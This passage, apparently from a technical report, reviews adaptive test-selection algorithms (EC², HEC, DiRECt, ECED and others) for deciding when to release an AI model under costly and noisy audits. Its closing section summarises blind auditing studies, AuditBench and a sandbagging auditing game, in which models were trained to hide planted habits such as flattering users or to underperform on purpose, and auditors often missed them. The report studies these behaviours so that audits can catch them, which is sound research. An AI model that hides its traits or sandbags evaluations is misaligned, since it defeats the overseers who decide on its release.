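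4. Weight each hyperedge by the product of its subregions' probabilities.
5. Run the audit that cuts the most weight on average per unit of cost, update the weights, and repeat until no hyperedges remain.

If k is too small, the hyperedges can all disappear before any one decision suits everything that is left. If it is too large, the algorithm does needless computation and its guarantee weakens. Javdani and colleagues use

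k = min(most regions containing any one hypothesis, most subregions inside any one region) + 1.

When regions don't overlap, each hypothesis belongs to one region, so k = 2 and HEC is the same as EC². When two regions partly overlap, a hypothesis in the overlap belongs to both, and each region contains two subregions, the overlap and the rest. Both terms in the formula are therefore 2, and k = 3. The extended running case has three decisions, but k is still 3 because no hypothesis is in more than two regions.

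In that case, the subregions are "neither hazard" (0.49), "A only" (0.21) and "B present" (0.30). A combination fails to fit inside one region only if it includes both the first and the last. There are three such combinations of size three, with a total weight of

0.49 × 0.30 × (0.49 + 0.21 + 0.30) = 0.147.

The alignment audit cuts all of this weight, for a score of 0.147 / 0.10 = 1.47. The capability audit cuts 0.0966 on average, for a score of 1.93. HEC therefore starts with the capability audit and incurs a cost of 0.12.

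Javdani and colleagues give this bound, with C and p_min defined as for EC²:

expected cost of HEC ≤ (k ln(1/p_min) + 1) × C.

The main drawback of HEC is its computing time, which can grow exponentially with k. On a film-recommendation problem with 12 regions, HEC took 0.026 seconds for k = 2, 0.071 seconds for k = 3, 2.5 seconds for k = 4 and up to two minutes for k = 5.

The time is not a problem when the only choices are release and hold, because two overlapping regions have only three subregions, which form ten combinations of size three. It could become a problem if a developer offered many levels of access and most of them were acceptable for a safe model.

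### DiRECt: one graph per decision

Chen and colleagues avoid hyperedges with the decision region edge cutting (DiRECt) algorithm, which builds a separate EC² graph for each decision. In the graph for restricted release, for example, the hypotheses under which restricted release is acceptable form one class, and the other hypotheses form one class per subregion. As in EC², edges join hypotheses in different classes.

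The developer can decide once the audits have cut every edge in any one graph, and doesn't need to know in advance which graph that will be. At that point, either that graph's decision is acceptable under every remaining hypothesis, or the remaining hypotheses all belong to one subregion and so share the same acceptable decisions.

DiRECt measures progress in all the graphs together. Write f_i for the share of the edge weight in graph i that the audits have cut. The combined score is

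f = 1 − ∏(1 − f_i).

The product multiplies the share of weight still uncut in each graph. When all the weight in any one graph has been cut, the product is zero and f reaches 1. If the audits have cut half the weight in each of two graphs, f is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. DiRECt runs the audit with the highest expected increase in f per unit of cost.

Grammel, Hellerstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Scenario Submodular Cover* that combining scores in this way can destroy adaptive submodularity. Chen and colleagues prove that the combined score remains adaptive submodular when the separate scores come from EC² graphs. Their proof assumes equally likely hypotheses, and they state that an earlier technique extends it to any prior.

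With m decisions, the first version of the bound has a factor of 2m ln(1/p_min) + 1. The m appears because the smallest uncut share in one graph may be as low as p_min², and f multiplies m such shares together. But decisions whose regions don't overlap can use the same graph. To find out how many graphs are needed, the developer can draw a map that links overlapping decisions and colour it so that linked decisions have different colours. With r colours, the bound becomes

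expected cost of DiRECt ≤ (2r ln(1/p_min) + 1) × C.

Two overlapping regions need two colours, so r = 2. In the extended running case, no hypothesis suits both full release and hold, so these decisions can share a colour and two colours are again enough. Finding the smallest number of colours is NP-hard in general, but this hardly matters for a handful of decisions. A quick method uses at most one more colour than the largest number of regions that any single region overlaps.

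### What "near-optimal" permits

The extended running case has two graphs. The first covers full release and hold, and is the EC² graph from the previous section, with a total weight of 0.2499. The second separates the two hypotheses that suit restricted release from the two that don't, and its weight is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

| Audit result | Probability | Share uncut, full release/hold graph | Share uncut, restricted release graph | f |
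|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability audit finds A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Capability audit is clean | 0.7 | 0.412 | 0.49 | 0.798 |
| Alignment audit finds B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment audit is clean | 0.7 | 0.412 | 0 | 1 |

The capability audit raises f to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.798 = 0.859 on average, so its score is 0.859 / 0.05 = 17.2. The alignment audit always raises f to 1, but its score is 1 / 0.10 = 10. DiRECt therefore starts with the capability audit, and its expected cost is 0.12, 20% more than the best policy's.

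The mistake comes from giving proportional credit for partial progress. After a clean capability audit, f is already about 0.8, but the developer still has to pay the full cost of the alignment audit to finish. DiRECt would run the alignment audit first only if it cost less than 0.058, although running it first is best at any cost up to 0.167. If the alignment audit cost 0.06, following DiRECt would cost 0.092, 53% more than necessary.

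The published bound allows a much higher cost. With r = 2 and p_min = 0.09, its factor is 10.6, so it guarantees only that DiRECt's cost is at most 1.06. Running both audits on every model costs just 0.15. HEC's factor is 8.2. For a problem this small, a developer should use two-step lookahead or backward induction, since both find the best policy.

Both bounds also depend on the theorem by Golovin and Krause whose proof failed. With the repaired theorem by Al-Thani and colleagues, the factors become 4 × (1 + k ln(1/p_min)) for HEC and 4 × (1 + 2r ln(1/p_min)) for DiRECt, or about 33 and 43 here.

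Later methods have guarantees that don't depend on the least likely hypothesis. Grammel and colleagues count the hyperedges that an audit cuts instead of adding up their weights, and get a factor that grows with k times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) proves a similar bound for an algorithm whose computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the overlap. The algorithm first ignores decisions and rules out hypotheses until no more remain than the largest region contains. It then looks for a suitable region.

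This first phase would do little for most release decisions because the hold region is so large. With ten possible hazards, 1,023 of the 1,024 hypotheses may call for holding. The general theorem behind the result also has a constant factor of 300 in its proof, so it shows how costs grow on very long menus but gives no useful guarantee for a short one.

### What the tolerance gives up

In the extended running case, restricted release is acceptable whenever full release is. A developer who runs only the alignment audit therefore never needs to fully release a model, even though 49% of models are safe. This policy is reasonable only if restricted release is almost as good as full release.

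Suppose that restricting a model without hazard B loses x, whether or not it has hazard A. Running the alignment audit alone then has an expected total loss of 0.10 + 0.7x, compared with 0.12 for the original two-audit sequence, which ends in full release or hold. The single audit is better only if x is below about 0.029. If holding back a safe model loses $100 million, restricting a model without hazard B would have to lose less than about $2.9 million. With x = 0.1, the single audit would have an expected total loss of 0.17.

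Like EC², decision region methods minimize only the cost of testing. They treat every decision within the tolerance as equally good. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because in many problems, such as medical diagnosis, the cost of tests and the value of decisions are measured in different units. A developer who can measure both in the same unit should compare the total losses before relying on a tolerance.

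The same comparison can justify a tolerance. If x were 0.01, the single audit would have a total loss of 0.107, and insisting on the ideal decision for every model would add more loss than it removed.

### How the algorithms performed

Chen and colleagues evaluated DiRECt on four problems, none of which involved AI releases. Javdani and colleagues had already evaluated HEC on versions of two of them. The researchers measured how many tests each method needed, which treats all tests as requiring the same resources.

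In the first problem, a robot arm had to push a button whose exact position was unknown. Chen and colleagues sampled 20,000 possible positions, with a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres in each direction and 7.5 degrees of rotation. In each test, the arm moved along a path until it touched something, which ruled out some positions. Each decision was a push, and its region contained all the positions in which that push would succeed.

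One simulation offered 25 pushes and varied the number of tests, while another offered 250 tests and varied the number of pushes. DiRECt generally did better than the other methods except the myopic value of information, which did about as well. HEC could not run because the decision regions overlapped too much. In the smaller version by Javdani and colleagues, with 2,000 positions, 50 pushes and 150 tests, the myopic rule performed essentially the same as HEC over 1,000 trials.

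The myopic rule seems to have done well because a single touch often made one of the pushes more likely to succeed, so the rule could account for its value without considering later tests. This explanation is more likely than the one both papers suggest, which is that the sequences were short. Two or three tests were usually enough in the smaller version, but the myopic rule fails in the original running case even though two audits are enough there.

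The second problem was to recommend a film by asking a user which of two films they preferred. The data covered 1,682 films and 943 users. The researchers sorted the films into overlapping groups, and the search ended when every film still consistent with the answers belonged to one group. Javdani and colleagues report the average number of questions:

| Method | 8 groups, each film in 2 | 12 groups, each film in 4 |
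|---|---|---|
| HEC | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| EC² | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Generalized binary search | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Myopic value of information | 10.3 | 8.8 |

EC² and generalized binary search did not use the overlaps to choose questions, but in these results they could stop as soon as one group contained every remaining film. HEC's advantage over them therefore comes from choosing better questions.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 12 groups and assigned each film to between one and six of them. DiRECt needed fewer questions than every method except HEC, and it ran much faster than HEC. When each film was in five groups, HEC had not chosen a single question after an hour.

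The third problem most resembles a release decision, because it has a few expensive investigations, a few possible actions and expert estimates of how good each action would be. Conservation biologists had introduced an eastern migratory population of whooping cranes, but the birds were failing to reproduce. A panel of experts proposed seven management strategies and eight hypotheses about the cause, and estimated how well each strategy would work under each hypothesis. Each test investigated a possible cause.

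Chen and colleagues allowed at most one flipped result in each outcome vector, which produced 37 noisy hypotheses, and tried a range of tolerances. HEC and DiRECt did about equally well, and both clearly outperformed the myopic rule and the other methods.

The myopic rule can still be a good choice if testing may end early. *Sequential Decision Making in Computational Sustainability Through Adaptive Submodularity* (Krause, Golovin and Converse, 2014) compared it with EC² on the same crane problem. With 10% noise, the myopic rule led to better decisions when only a few tests had been run, but EC² did better after more tests. With 30% noise, EC² did better from the start.

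The fourth problem was to find which of six economic theories best explained a person's choices between lotteries. Chen and colleagues treated predictions within a tolerance of each other as interchangeable. DiRECt performed best on simulated answers.

These results compare the algorithms only with one another, not with the best possible policy, so they don't show how close to optimal DiRECt came. The tests also had equal costs, so the results wouldn't show the kind of mistake that DiRECt makes in the extended running case. If the two audits in that case cost the same, DiRECt would score the alignment audit at 1 and the capability audit at 0.859, and would correctly run the alignment audit first.

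### Long menus and missing hypotheses

DiRECt's computing time grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. It scales much better than HEC, but the number of hypotheses can be enormous. For example, thirty pass/fail audits have about a billion possible outcome vectors.

Choudhury and colleagues developed BISECT, a faster version of DiRECt for tests with independent results. It treats each decision as a list of tests that must all come back clean, so it does not need to enumerate the outcome vectors. Its computing time grows with the number of tests instead of doubling with each one, and it has the same guarantee. BISECT suits a developer with several levels of access, for example one that requires a clean alignment audit for restricted release and both audits clean for full release. However, it keeps testing until it has confirmed one of these options or ruled them all out, so it would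 not hold a model after finding hazard A if restricted release was still possible.

When test results are not independent, a developer can work from a sample of hypotheses, though the sample may not include the model's true state. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) extends DiRECt's guarantee to this situation, adding a term proportional to the cost of running every test.

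Choudhury, Srinivasa and Scherer (2017), in *Bayesian Active Edge Evaluation on Expensive Graphs*, warn that DiRECt can then stop without finding a valid decision. To avoid this when planning robot paths around obstacles, they start with DiRECt and switch to BISECT once the results have ruled out nearly all the sampled hypotheses. In one simulated helicopter flight, this combination found a clear path after 20 checks, while a standard planner needed 590.

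A developer could take the same warning from audit results that match almost none of the listed hypotheses, but only if the unlisted hazard affects a result. A model with a third hazard that neither the capability audit nor the alignment audit can detect would pass both, as a safe model would, and the developer would release it.

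## What noise does to the guarantees

Real audits sometimes miss a hazard or report one that isn't there. These errors limit what a developer can conclude from a result and weaken most of the guarantees described so far. In the running case, suppose the capability and alignment audits each have a false-alarm rate of 10%, their errors are independent, and the full review is unavailable.

### Two audits that can be wrong

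Suppose each audit also misses 20% of hazards. A pass on the capability audit then lowers the probability of hazard A from 0.3 to 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.087, and a pass on the alignment audit does the same for hazard B. After two passes, the probability of at least one hazard is 1 − 0.913² = 0.166, still above the release threshold of 0.1. Two passes are the best possible result, so no result permits release, and the developer should hold the model without testing it.

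With a miss rate of 10%, a model that passes both audits has a 0.089 probability of having a hazard, which is low enough for the developer to release it. But testing is still not worth its cost. About 3.9% of all models have a hazard and pass both audits, and releasing them adds 0.348 to the expected loss. Another 9.3% are safe but fail an audit, and holding them adds 0.093. The expected loss before audit costs is therefore 0.441, which is only 0.049 less than the 0.49 lost by holding every model untested, while the audits cost 0.05 + 0.66 × 0.10 = 0.116.

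EC² runs them regardless, because two passes support release and any failure supports holding, which leaves edges to cut.

| Miss rate | P(hazard) after two passes | Loss from EC²'s final decision | Cost of audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.093 | 0.113 | 0.206 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.265 | 0.115 | 0.380 |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.441 | 0.116 | 0.557 |
| 20% | 0.166 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |

EC² does worse when audits have a 10% miss rate than when they have a 20% miss rate. At 20%, the right decision is to hold the release whatever the two audits find, so EC² has no edges to cut and stops at once. Testing is worthwhile only if the miss rate is below about 8%, but EC² keeps testing up to about 11%, so at 10% it runs audits that aren't worthwhile.

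The earlier check, which compares the cost of finishing the audits with the loss from deciding now, fails here because 0.116 is well below 0.49. The developer has to add the loss that remains after testing, which was zero when audits made no errors. Backward induction includes this loss automatically. If each audit runs only once, noise doesn't increase the number of states of knowledge, so a developer with a short menu of audits can still compute the best policy exactly.

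### Repeating an audit

If the noise is independent, each run of an audit provides new evidence. With a 20% miss rate, a model with hazard A passes the capability audit twice with probability 0.04, while a model without it passes twice with probability 0.81. Two passes therefore lower the probability of A to 0.012 / 0.579 = 0.021. If the model passes both audits twice, the probability of any hazard is 0.041, and the developer can release it. All four passes are necessary because three leave the probability at 0.106.

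If the developer holds the model at the first failure and releases it after four passes, the audits add an average of 0.182 to the loss and the final decision adds 0.292, for a total of 0.475. This is slightly better than holding every model without testing. With a 10% miss rate, the same policy has a total loss of 0.377, although running each audit once was worse than not testing.

Persistent noise removes this benefit, because the second run repeats the first one's error. Four passes then provide no more evidence than two, and the probability of a hazard stays at 0.166.

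A developer who mistakes persistent noise for independent noise would estimate the probability of a hazard at 0.041 and release the model. The expected loss, including the audits, would be about 1.01, twice the loss from holding every model untested.

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an audit is accurate. With independent noise at these rates, two runs would disagree on 18% of models without the hazard and 32% of models with it. If repeated runs on many models almost never disagree, the errors may be rare or persistent.

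Jia and colleagues point out that persistent noise is the more general assumption. A method designed for it can also handle independent noise, because the developer can list each repeat of an audit as a separate audit on the menu.

### Treating each set of results as a hypothesis

EC² can handle noise if the developer replaces each hypothesis with the outcome vectors it could produce. Golovin and colleagues begin with a simple case in which exactly one test gives the wrong result, and each test is equally likely to be the faulty one. With n tests, each hypothesis becomes n noisy copies, one for each test that could be wrong. If every pair of hypotheses predicts different results on at least three tests, no two hypotheses share a copy, so running all the tests still identifies the true hypothesis. EC² groups the copies of each hypothesis into one class and only has to identify the right class.

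The hypotheses in the running case are too similar for this. "Neither hazard" and "A only" predict different results on just one audit, so a single error can make one look like the other. In such cases, Golovin and colleagues group the outcome vectors by the decision that minimizes expected loss given all the results. With a 10% miss rate, the vector with two passes goes into the release class and the other three go into the hold class.

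EC²'s noiseless bound then applies with p_min replaced by p′, the probability of the least likely combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors. The errors can depend on each other in any way. The published factor is 2 ln(1/p′) + 1, but the repaired theorem by Al-Thani and colleagues gives 4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p′)).

But p′ can be very small. In the running case with 10% error rates, the least likely combination is that both hazards are present and both audits miss them, which has probability 0.09 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009, so even the published factor is 15. By comparison, running both audits on every model costs only 29% more than EC² does.

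When n pass/fail audits can all err, all 2^n outcome vectors may be possible. The least likely then has a probability of at most 1/2^n, so the published factor is at least 1.39n + 1 and the repaired one is at least 5.5n + 4. If the audits cost the same, running all of them already guarantees a factor of n, so neither bound improves on that.

The guarantee can be informative when errors are rare and follow a few known patterns. If exactly one of 30 results is wrong, p′ is a thirtieth of p_min. This adds 6.8 to the published factor, which may stay below 30, but it adds 27 to the repaired factor, which will then exceed 30 in almost any realistic case.

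Recent improvements for error-free tests don't solve the problem. Zhuo and Nagarajan prove an approximation factor of 8 ln N for identifying one of N hypotheses, with any costs and probabilities. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) gives a greedy method with factors below 7.3 log₂ N for average cost and 3.65 log₂ N for worst-case cost. With N = 2^n, these bounds are about 5.5n, 7.3n and 3.65n. Both methods identify the exact outcome vector, which takes all n audits when every vector is possible.

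### A faster approximation without a bound

Listing 2^n outcome vectors is also slow, so Golovin and colleagues propose an approximation called EffECXtive. It keeps track only of the probability of each hypothesis, updated by Bayes' rule after each result. The score of a test is

Σ P(x) × Σ P(h | x)² − Σ P(h)²,

where x is a possible result and h a hypothesis. The sum of squares is 1 when the developer is certain and falls as the probability spreads over more hypotheses. The score is therefore a kind of information gain, with a different measure of uncertainty from entropy.

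Golovin and colleagues do not prove a bound for EffECXtive, and one of their examples shows why a general bound is impossible. The example is a search for a faulty component using a test rig that may be wired in reverse. Like information gain, EffECXtive gives the wiring test a score of zero and therefore needs about 512 tests, while EC² needs 11.

### Reweighting edges by Bayes' rule

A noisy result rarely rules out a hypothesis completely, so it cuts few edges. One alternative is to shrink each edge by multiplying its weight by the probability of the observed result under each of its two hypotheses. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) show in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* that this can make a useless test look better than a useful one.

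Their example has three hypotheses with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first two call for one decision and the third for another, so there are two edges, with a total weight of 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24. One test is a coin flip, where each result has a probability of 0.5 under every hypothesis. Every edge therefore keeps a quarter of its weight, and the test removes 0.18.

The other test shows without error whether the first hypothesis is true. If it is, which happens with probability 0.2, the test removes all 0.24. Otherwise, it removes only the edge of weight 0.08. The average weight removed is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.112, so the rule picks the coin flip.

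The same thing happens in the running case, even with error-free audits. The total edge weight is 0.2499, and the capability audit reduces it by 0.1779 on average. A coin flip would reduce it by three quarters, or 0.1874. If the menu contained many coin flips at the same price as the capability audit, the rule would keep choosing them, because each one shrinks all the edges in the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged.

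Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 after each result would stop coin flips from scoring above zero. But Chen and colleagues note that it could also give a very informative test a score of zero.

### ECED: discounting by likelihood ratios

Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, equivalence class edge discounting (ECED), penalizes a hypothesis only when the result is not the one it predicts. For hypothesis h and result x, the discount is

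λ(h, x) = P(x | h) / (the probability of the most likely result under h).

If h predicts the result x, λ is 1 and h keeps its full weight. In the running case with 10% error rates, "A only" predicts a failure on the capability audit, so its discount after a pass is 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9.

The score of a test is the average, over its possible results, of

Σ w(h, h′) × [(1 − λ(h, x) λ(h′, x)) − (1 − max λ(g, x)²)],

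where the sum runs over all edges, w is an edge's weight, and the maximum is over all hypotheses g. The first part is the share of the weight that the discounts remove. The second is an offset that brings the score of any uninformative test to zero. For a coin flip, every λ is 1 and both parts are zero. ECED uses these discounts only to choose the next test. After the result, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

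The paper's proof uses an offset that is somewhat larger for informative tests. With that version, the score of a pass/fail test with error rate ε is the EC² score of an error-free version of the same test, multiplied by

((1 − 2ε) / (1 − ε))².

This multiplier is 0.79 for an error rate of 10%, 0.56 for 20% and zero for 50%, which is no better than a coin flip. At a 10% error rate, the capability audit's score in the running case falls from 0.1779 to 0.141. The multiplier gives a quick way to compare audits with different error rates.

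Chen and colleagues prove that ECED brings the expected probability of a wrong answer below a target δ within

constant × k / (1 − 2ε)² × [ln(kN/δ) × ln(N/δ)]²

tests. Here N is the number of hypotheses, ε is the error rate of the noisiest test on the menu, and k is the largest number of tests that the best policy could need. The term (1 − 2ε)² raises the bound by a factor of 1.6 when ε is 0.1, by 2.8 when it is 0.2, and by 25 when it is 0.4. A single very noisy audit weakens the guarantee even if ECED never runs it.

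The probability of error lacks adaptive submodularity, so the proof uses another measure of uncertainty, which can be small only if the probability of error is small. Each test that ECED chooses reduces this measure by at least (1 − 2ε)²/16 of the edge weight that an error-free version would cut, apart from a small correction. The error-free edge weight is adaptive submodular, so the proof can compare one step of ECED with all k steps of the best policy. Because k is a worst-case number of tests, the argument doesn't need the averaging over results that went wrong in Golovin and Krause's proof.

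The theorem applies only when results are pass or fail and all tests cost the same, but the two audits in the running case have different costs. Errors on different tests must also be independent once the hypothesis is known. Each test's error rate must be the same for every hypothesis, so its miss rate must equal its false-alarm rate. This excludes an audit with 20% misses and 10% false alarms.

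The best policy in the comparison also has to meet a much stricter error target than ECED does. With four hypotheses and a δ of 0.1, the constants in the proof require it to be wrong only a few times in a million. Any policy that runs the two 10% audits once each is wrong at least 13% of the time, so the policy in the comparison doesn't exist. Even if it did, the logarithms alone would multiply k by about 260.

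ECED also penalizes holding back a safe model as much as releasing a hazardous one. A developer could use ECED's scores to order the audits but should still apply its own threshold when deciding whether to release.

### Noisy decision trees

Jia and colleagues study noisy tests but assume the developer knows which results are random under each hypothesis. Their table has a row for each test and a column for each hypothesis. Each entry is pass, fail or random, where random means that the test is a coin flip if that hypothesis is true. The noise is persistent, so repeating a test gives the same result. A capability audit might fit this description if it is reliable for models that perform as well as they can and gives arbitrary results for models that don't.

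The goal is to identify the true hypothesis with no chance of error. A result rules out a hypothesis only if it contradicts a definite entry, so for every two hypotheses there must be a test whose entries for them are both definite and differ from each other.

Write c for the largest number of random entries for any one hypothesis and r for the largest number for any one test. Jia and colleagues prove a factor of

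constant × (min(c, r) + ln N).

The c comes from splitting each hypothesis into copies, one for each way its random entries could turn out. A hypothesis with c random entries has 2^c copies, so the logarithm of the total number of copies can be as large as ln N + 0.69c. Listing every copy could take exponential time, but Jia and colleagues found a way to compute the scores without doing so. Their bound in terms of r needs a different score, which counts the original hypotheses instead of the copies.

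The factor improves again when almost every entry is random. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses, and each test has at most 32 definite passes and 32 definite failures. Each result can then rule out at most 32 hypotheses, so any policy needs at least 32 tests to rule out 1,023. Jia and colleagues' algorithm picks the test with the most definite entries among the remaining hypotheses. Each time the number of tests reaches a power of two, it also checks a shortlist of the hypotheses for which the fewest results so far were random. These checks take few tests compared with the number any policy needs, so the factor is again a constant times ln N. This version has at most a 1/N chance of error.

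A policy with a low factor can still be expensive. The factor compares the policy's cost with the best possible cost under the same noise, and that noise may have made even the best policy expensive.

If no test reliably separates some hypotheses, the developer has to accept a group of them as the answer. The factor then grows by d, the largest number of other hypotheses that any one hypothesis can be confused with.

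These results are hard to apply to release decisions because they require zero error. If an audit has a 10% miss rate, a pass never rules out the hazard, so a developer who insisted on certainty would have to hold back every model. When the running case includes errors, no entry is definite, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Audits that can be repeated

Research on active sequential hypothesis testing assumes the opposite, that errors are independent and tests can be repeated. Gan, Jia and Li (2021) proved the first approximation guarantees for this problem in *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. The developer sets a target δ, and the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis must be at most δ, whichever hypothesis is true.

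Their method needs a measure of how well a test separates two hypotheses. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both hypotheses give the same probabilities for the test's results and grows as those probabilities move apart. Write s for the smallest divergence above zero for any test and any two hypotheses. The fully adaptive method has these steps:

1. Treat each test as a block of about ln(N/δ) / s repeats, using the value of s for that test.
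2. For each block, count how many of the remaining hypotheses it would rule out in the worst case, and divide by the number of repeats.
3. Run the block with the highest score and average its results.
4. Rule out every hypothesis that doesn't predict the value closest to that average. Return to step 2 until one hypothesis remains.

The expected number of tests is at most C × ln(N/δ) × ln N / s times the optimum, where C is a constant. This factor doesn't depend on the number of available tests. Gan and colleagues also prove a similar bound for a developer who has to fix the order of the tests in advance but can stop at any time.

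Repeating every test until it is almost error-free can be wasteful. In the running case with 20% misses and 10% false alarms, s is 1.15 for both audits. With δ = 0.05, the method runs each audit four times, for a total cost of 0.60. Holding the model without testing it gives a loss of only 0.49, and the policy that requires two passes on each audit has a total loss of 0.475.

Two papers from 2025 examine the causes of such waste. *Multi-Stage Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Clustered Hypotheses* (2025) points out that Gan and colleagues' method always repeats a test enough times to separate the two hypotheses that are hardest to distinguish. In the paper's own method, the number of repeats depends on which hypothesis is true. The paper argues that this method needs fewer samples if both methods run the tests in the same order, although its estimate is exact only as δ approaches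 zero.

*Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) allows tests to have different costs. It warns that low-cost tests may be unable to separate some hypotheses, or may need so many repeats that one high-cost test would cost less overall. In the running case, an error-free full review would cost 0.45, less than the total loss of 0.475 from repeating the two 20% audits. The full review was the wrong choice when the low-cost audits made no errors.

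The developer also has to decide how to divide repeat tests among the audits. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (Soloviev and Halpern, 2020) gives an example in which an even split is a mistake. In release terms, suppose a model is safe if at least one of two safeguards works. Each works with probability 0.5, and each test is right three times in four. The developer can run two tests. It gains 1 for a correct verdict, loses 16 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for giving no verdict.

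If the developer tests one safeguard twice and it passes both times, the chance that neither safeguard works is 5%, low enough to call the model safe. This strategy gains 0.047 on average. If each safeguard passes one test, the chance that neither works is 6.25%, which is too high. A developer who called the model safe anyway would lose 0.016 on average. Testing all safeguards equally can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy, while choosing at random which safeguards to test has a positive expected payoff whenever any strategy does.

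The running case requires the reverse approach because the developer has to rule out both hazards. The probability of hazard B stays at 0.3 no matter how many times the model passes the capability audit.

### The guarantees side by side

In the table, n is the number of audits and N the number of hypotheses. The other symbols are as defined above.

| Method | Errors allowed | Guaranteed factor | Main weakness |
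|---|---|---|---|
| EC² on outcome vectors | any, including correlated | 4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p′)) | exceeds n if all 2^n vectors are possible |
| EffECXtive | any with known probabilities | none | scores an audit at zero if it only helps to interpret others |
| EC² with Bayes weights | any with known probabilities | none | can pick a coin flip |
| ECED | independent between audits, same rate for every hypothesis | constant × [ln(kN/δ) ln(N/δ)]² / (1 − 2ε)² | pass/fail results and equal costs only; the optimum must meet a stricter error target |
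| Noisy decision trees | coin flips in known places, all other results error-free | constant × (min(c, r) + ln N) | needs an error-free way to separate every two hypotheses |
| Greedy sequential testing | independent on every run | constant × ln(N/δ) ln N / s | fails if errors persist |

None of these guarantees covers the expected total loss.

### Experiments with noisy tests

Golovin and colleagues tested EffECXtive on a smaller version of the lottery problem from the DiRECt experiments, with four economic theories and payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10. They simulated 1,000 people whose choices were partly random. When the parameters of each theory were fixed, EffECXtive identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain, which did better than choosing tests at random.

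Myopic value of information, generalized binary search and uncertainty sampling all did significantly worse than choosing tests at random. Uncertainty sampling picks the test whose result is hardest to predict, so it probably failed because it favored noisy tests whose results were close to coin flips. The myopic rule may have failed because a single noisy result seldom changes which theory is most likely, so most tests score close to zero.

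EffECXtive's advantage disappeared when the parameters were also uncertain. In 500 simulations, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive, and both still beat random choice. Golovin and colleagues then used EffECXtive to choose 30 questions for each of 11 human subjects. Seven behaved most like people who maximize their expected winnings.

Chen and colleagues tested ECED on a larger version of this problem, with six theories and about 16,000 possible questions. Over 1,000 trials, ECED and EC² with Bayes weights performed about equally well, so the flaw in the Bayes weights did no visible harm there. It may have mattered in a second problem, learning a person's preferences from pairwise comparisons. ECED had the lowest error throughout, while EC² with Bayes weights did poorly, possibly because it chose noisy and uninformative questions. ECED needed about 12 questions to reach zero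 error when answers were almost free of noise, and many more when they were noisier.

These experiments compare methods only with one another. Jia and colleagues also compared theirs with a lower limit on what any policy could achieve, using data on toxic chemicals and 78 yes/no tests. They treated unknown results as random and kept 255 chemicals that the tests could tell apart. One chemical had 45 random results, and one test had 245. The table shows the average number of tests.

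| Prior over chemicals | Lower limit | Adaptive method | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7.99 | 8.36 | 11.57 |
| Moderately uneven | 7.70 | 8.18 | 12.00 |
| Very uneven | 6.22 | 7.37 | 11.98 |

The adaptive method stayed within about 5% of the limit when the chemicals were equally likely and within 19% when their probabilities were very uneven. With 45 random entries for one chemical, the theoretical bound would have allowed far more tests. The fixed order needed 45% to 93% more tests than the limit, so adapting to results still saved tests despite the noise.

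Gan and colleagues ran experiments with repeatable tests on simulated problems and on genetic data from cancer patients. The cancer problem had eight types of cancer and 23,135 possible tests, each for mutations in a short stretch of DNA. Their adaptive method needed fewer tests than an earlier method by Naghshvar and Javidi at the same accuracy, and it could identify the right cancer 97% of the time. To get these results, Gan and colleagues repeated tests fewer times than their theorem requires and allowed later results to bring back hypotheses they had ruled out.

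## Errors in real audits

Depending on the theorem, the guarantees for noisy audits require that the developer knows the error rates, that misses are as frequent as false alarms, that errors in different audits are independent, or that the list of hypotheses includes the truth. Researchers have begun testing AI audits on models with known flaws, and the results so far give little support to any of these assumptions.

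### Blind tests with planted flaws

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 unwelcome habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted habit. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each set-up.

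The agent found the habit in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, so it still missed the habit in 42% of runs with that tool. Human teams may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, but all four were looking for the same objective.

In the running case, suppose the developer has ruled out hazard A, and the alignment audit misses 42% of models with hazard B but raises no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.15, which is still above the release threshold. The miss rate would have to be below 26% for one clean result to permit release.

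Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether human auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were honest, though some had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. The team wrote that it was confident only one of the five should be deployed, and it chose the sandbagger it had missed.

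The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger.

| Test | Flawed models missed | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, chat only | 64.5% of runs | not measured, since every model had a flaw |
| AuditBench, best extra tool | 42.0% of runs | not measured |
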